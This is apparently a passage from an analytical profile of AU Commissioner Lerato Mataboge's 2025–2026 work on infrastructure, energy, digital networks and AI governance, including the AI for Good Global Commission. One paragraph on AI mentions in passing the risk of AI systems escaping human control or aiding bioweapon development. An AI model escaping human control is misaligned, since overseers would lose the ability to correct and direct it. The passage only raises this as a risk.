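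The main event of the year for her department was the Third Summit on Financing for Infrastructure Development, which opened in Luanda, Angola, on 28 October. The African Union lists the Angolan government, the AU Commission and the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, as hosts. Preparations included a four-day event in June. Angola's president and the AU Commission's chairperson, Mahamoud Ali Youssouf, both addressed the summit. Mataboge's department probably did much of the Commission's preparation, but with three hosts it is hard to say how much she contributed to the result.

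The summit produced the Luanda Declaration on Financing Africa's Infrastructure Development, which the African Union published on 5 November in the name of the heads of state and government. It probably has the most senior endorsement of any infrastructure text during Mataboge's term. The declaration isn't binding, so the summit's value depends on the projects that later get signed financing agreements.

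### Davos, January 2026

Mataboge led the AU Commission's delegation to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The fullest account, the African Union's press release *AUC Commissioner Mataboge at Davos 2026 Declares Africa the Architect* (2026), credits the delegation with "critical political and institutional support" for a new model of infrastructure but names no investor who committed money.

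Her main digital proposal was a continental fibre backbone, a network of high-capacity cables across Africa. She said more than 80% of Africa's internet traffic goes through other continents, though the press release gives no source for the figure. A message from one African country to its neighbour may travel to Europe and back, which costs more and makes African users depend on foreign networks.

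This detour happens when two networks have no direct connection nearby. Each then pays a larger international provider to carry its traffic, and those providers may connect only in a European city. One remedy is an internet exchange point, a site where local networks connect and swap traffic directly. The African Union already promotes these exchanges as a way to cut costs and delays. Exchanges in different countries still need cables between them, which the backbone would supply.

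The AU's leading project of this kind is the Trans-Saharan Optic Fibre Broadband Project, which would link Algeria, Niger, Nigeria and Chad. It was already on the PIDA list, so Mataboge inherited it. At Davos the AU reaffirmed its commitment to the project but announced no new funding or completion date.

A backbone would help when both ends of a connection are in Africa, but a video stored in Frankfurt would still have to come from Frankfurt. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) puts the continent's share of world data centre capacity at under 1%. Without more data centres, much of the traffic would still cross the sea, however good the cables were.

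The press release links the backbone to a digital single market by 2030, in which compatible systems and similar national rules would let companies sell digital services across borders. That goal and its date come from the AU's existing Digital Transformation Strategy. Africa looks very unlikely to have a complete single market by then. Governments would have to align their rules within four years, and Munga cites ITU statistics showing that only 36% of Africans use the internet. Mataboge said that connection numbers are a poor measure on their own and that what matters is how far citizens are included. Her example was Wasini Island in Kenya, where she said digital public services were reaching a remote community.

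Mataboge argued that African industry needs baseload power, meaning electricity available around the clock, and presented nuclear power as one source. According to the AU, Africa has about 20% of the world's identified uranium but uses only 0.6% of the world's nuclear electricity. She said the continent was moving from being just an exporter of resources to being an "energy beneficiary". The AU supports the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Egypt and Ghana.

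The uranium comparison is striking, but the need for reliable power is a stronger argument for nuclear energy. Having uranium matters little to whether nuclear power makes sense for a given country, because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Most of the money goes into building the reactor, which also needs a grid large enough to absorb its output. Countries with no uranium run large nuclear programmes, and a country with plenty of it may still be unable to borrow enough for one reactor.

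Mataboge sought to address the shortage of money with African capital. She said that African institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, together manage over US$1 trillion, and that the AU wanted more of this money invested in African infrastructure. This develops the "Africa Inc." idea from her campaign, which gave African investors the leading role.

The trillion is savings that the investors have already placed somewhere, though. During her campaign, she wanted infrastructure spending to rise by at least US$73 billion a year. To supply all of that, these investors would have to move more than 7% of their total assets into infrastructure every year. Pension funds also have a duty to protect their members' money, so they avoid projects that may never pay them back. At Davos, she and Daniel Mminele, chairperson of the South African bank Nedbank, agreed that African financial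 institutions should "de-risk" projects, which usually means that a public lender guarantees loans or takes the first losses. Such guarantees can attract private money, but they also need funding.

She also met South Africa's electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa. They discussed a ten-year investment plan for cross-border power lines and power stations. They also discussed an African Energy Efficiency Facility, which South Africa had proposed during its G20 presidency to raise money for saving energy in industry. The press release describes progress towards getting the facility running, so it was probably not yet funding anything.

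### Electricity and transport, March to May 2026

In March Mataboge put numbers on the electricity problem in a speech in Cape Town. The conference organiser African Energy Week's *AU Commissioner Mataboge Joins AEW 2026 as Continent Scales Interconnected Energy Infrastructure* (2026) reports them:

- Africa has about 245 gigawatts of installed generating capacity.
- The average African uses around 600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, about a fifth of the world average.
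- To close the gap, 90 to 100 million more people would have to get electricity every year.
- This would take about US$200 billion of investment a year by 2030, compared with about US$45 billion now.

During her campaign, Mataboge set a target of at least US$150 billion a year for all infrastructure, including roads, railways and digital networks. By March 2026 she was saying that electricity alone needed US$200 billion. The two figures may rest on different definitions, but if the newer one is right, meeting her original target would still leave Africa far short of what it needs.

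According to African Energy Week, she is overseeing work to get the African Single Electricity Market running. The market would join the continent's regional power pools, in which neighbouring countries trade electricity, so that a country with spare hydropower could sell it to buyers several borders away. The AU had credited her predecessor with establishing the market, but much work evidently remained. African Energy Week acknowledges that the AU's power plans have been "in development for years" and that the difficulty is turning them into projects that private investors will finance.

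Transport and energy ministers met at the Sandton Convention Centre in Johannesburg from 27 to 30 April for the fifth ordinary session of their specialised technical committee, which made the clearest decisions by an AU body on her portfolio. The main results, according to the African Union, were that the ministers endorsed policy and regulatory frameworks for shipping and the Pan-African Action Plan for Active Mobility, which is about walking and cycling. Road safety was also on the agenda.

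Officials had met first to review the papers, and the director of Mataboge's department addressed them. Mataboge can take some credit for getting the texts to the ministers, but national and city governments would still have to pay for pavements, cycle lanes and port inspections.

### What she has said about AI

Mataboge made her most detailed remarks on AI in 2025, on a panel at a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa during Ethiopia's ETEX technology fair. PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration* reports that she named four obstacles to the use of AI in Africa: poor digital infrastructure, a shortage of skills, a lack of good datasets and too little funding.

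She was also worried about inequality within Africa. She said that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of AI start-up funding in the first quarter of 2025. "AI should help narrow the digital divide, not widen it," she said. She added that the people who design future AI systems "must be African, educated in Africa, and working to solve African problems". According to PIDA, Africa has only 3% of the world's AI talent.

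On 17 February 2026 she signed a memorandum of understanding with Google at the AU's headquarters. According to the African Union (2026), the two organisations will work together on AI and cloud infrastructure, skills, research, start-ups, and policy for responsible AI. At the signing Mataboge described the approach of the AU's Continental AI Strategy as "ethical, responsible, inclusive, and development oriented". Google's representative, Charles Murito, announced AI training for African public officials and free access to Google's Gemini Pro and NotebookLM. Google also aims to train 3 million students and teachers by 2030.

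This is the most concrete AI agreement of her term, but such memoranda are usually not binding, and the AU's announcement gives no budget. The AU describes the aim as "sovereign digital capacity", which fits awkwardly with free access to an American company's products. Students and officials who learn on Google's tools may well come to depend on them. However, Munga reports that only 5% of Africa's AI talent can get the computing power they need. Developers can't easily wait for the continent to build its own, so some dependence is probably unavoidable for now. A better test of sovereignty would be whether the agreement leaves African institutions with data centres and models they control, and the announcement includes no commitment to either.

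Mataboge's public statements on AI are about access, infrastructure, skills and African control. She uses words such as "ethical" and "responsible", but does not seem to have publicly discussed catastrophic risks, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. Others at the same international events have discussed them. In July 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, warned that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, Common Dreams reported. Mataboge's priorities are understandable when so many Africans lack electricity, but severe AI accidents or misuse could affect African countries even if they did not build the technology.

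More senior AU figures than Mataboge also speak on AI. The AU Commission's deputy chairperson, Selma Malika Haddadi, gave the opening address at the 2025 dialogue. Haddadi also gave the keynote at a G20 dialogue on AI for Africa, where she greeted Mataboge among the guests, according to the African Union. The Peace and Security Council discussed AI on 16 April 2026. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* reports that the council acknowledged the Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU Assembly's champion for AI and digital health. The institute thinks that Africa's plans for governing AI will remain aspirations without massive investment in power, connectivity and computing. Mataboge holds a similar view, and her portfolio covers these areas.

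### The AI for Good Global Commission

On 2 July 2026 the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Mataboge as a founding member. The new commission is an advisory group, and her seat is its only connection with the AU Commission. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it.

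The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview* gives the group's purpose as finding practical ways to strengthen trust in AI, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability. Members are to consider the lack of infrastructure and of data in many languages, the concentration of computing power, and the effect of generative AI on people's judgement and learning. They are also to consider how societies should respond to "unintended consequences or negative outcomes". That wording is broad enough to include serious safety risks, so Mataboge could raise them there.

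The group meets once a year and issues calls to action. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that it has no power to make rules. Its influence will depend on whether its members change what their own companies and governments do.

ITEdgeNews published the names of all 44 founding members. They fall into these groups:

| Members | Number | Examples |
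|---|---|---|
| Companies and investment funds | 27 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, MTN, Nvidia, ZTE |
| National governments | 8 | Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore, Togo |
| International organisations | 6 | African Union, ITU, UNESCO, World Trade Organization |
| Other bodies | 3 | The B Team, GSMA, Human Technology Foundation |

Four of the eight government members are African, and Mataboge represents the AU as well. Munga, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sees this as a chance for the African members to agree on shared priorities and put them on the agenda. She suggests using the companies' presence to raise money, since a proposed US$60 billion Africa AI Fund has made little progress so far.

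Munga is also cautious, because the ITU modelled the group on its earlier Broadband Commission. Over 15 years, that commission made more than 70 policy recommendations and helped start a scheme to connect schools, but it missed several of its main targets, including getting everyone online. In *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), Axios also doubted that such a varied group could agree on concrete goals, but thought it might be most successful at bringing AI to people without internet access. That is the goal closest to Mataboge's work.

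The first meeting took place in Geneva during the ITU's AI summit of 7 to 10 July. The ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) says members called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI. It doesn't quote Mataboge, and it isn't clear whether she attended.

The membership drew immediate criticism. More than 45 organisations and experts signed ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), which objects to the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation". They argued that governments and companies alone should not shape AI governance, and asked the ITU to add independent members from civil society and academia and to explain how the new body would fit in with the UN's other work on AI. Several signatories, including CIPESA, KICTANet and Paradigm Initiative, work on digital rights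 in Africa, so Mataboge might be expected to consult some of the excluded groups.

One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that organisations working on the ground are the first to hear from people AI has harmed. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now complained that the summit had spent the week "listening to what the industry say 'good' means".

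The criticism is mostly fair. Companies and funds hold 61% of the seats, and no member represents a university. Civil society has some representation, since the Human Technology Foundation and the B Team are non-profits, but the B Team is an organisation of business leaders and neither is a watchdog for people affected by AI.

The ITU does not seem to have replied to the letter directly. Insurgente's *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026) summarises the organisers' general defence, which is that industry is essential for closing the digital divide. The defence has some merit, because companies own most of the networks and computing power involved. It explains why companies have seats, but not why academics and campaigners have none.

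The organisers have since revised the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page. An earlier version listed civil society among the sectors whose leaders the commission brings together. The later version dropped those words and added that new members would join to widen the range of "stakeholder perspectives". That may be a partial concession, though it doesn't promise civil society any seats.

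Also in July, Mataboge met Ayman Essam, the chief external affairs officer of Vodacom, a mobile phone company that operates in eight African markets. Telecompaper's *Vodacom Group and African Union Commission discuss developing digital infrastructure and AI* says they discussed the foundations that digital infrastructure and AI would need, and reports no agreement or investment. Vodacom's parent company, Vodafone, has a seat on the AI for Good Global Commission. It is sensible for Mataboge to talk to phone companies, since they would build much of the infrastructure she wants. Together with the Google agreement and the Geneva group, the meeting also means that her best-documented AI work outside the AU is with large companies.

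### Campaign promises so far

Three of her campaign promises are specific enough to check against what has happened since.

| Promise | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Raise infrastructure spending from US$77 billion to at least US$150 billion a year | No published total shows an increase. Her own figure for investment in electricity is about US$45 billion a year, against a need of US$200 billion. |
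| Set up a central portal of energy, digital and infrastructure projects | There is no sign of a launch. The AU's ten-year investment plan lists cross-border electricity projects, which is only part of what she promised. |
| Produce a renewable energy masterplan | She oversees a Continental Power Systems Masterplan, but it seems to predate her and covers the power system as a whole. |

She set no deadlines and has more than two years left in her term, so it is too early to call any of these promises broken. The spending target depends mostly on governments and lenders. The portal is a fairer test of her own performance because her department could build one at modest cost without waiting for 55 governments.

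### Latest activity and present post

African Energy Week announced in May that Mataboge would speak at its conference in Cape Town from 12 to 16 October 2026. It is unclear whether she did. Xinhua's *African Energy Week opens in Cape Town* (2026) reports speeches at the official opening on 13 October by South Africa's deputy petroleum minister, Phumzile Mgcina, and Senegal's energy minister, El Hadji Abdourahmane Diouf, but does not mention Mataboge. Both speakers called for closer links between African energy systems, which is also Mataboge's policy.

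Her last well-documented activities are therefore from the middle of the year. She received Ghana's incoming ambassador to the AU in late June, according to the African Union, and the Geneva appointment and the Vodacom meeting followed in July. Her AI for Good Global Commission member profile, *H.E. Lerato Dorothy Mataboge*, still gave her AU title in August. No resignation or successor seems to have been reported since, and her term runs until early 2029, so she is almost certainly still the AU's Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy.
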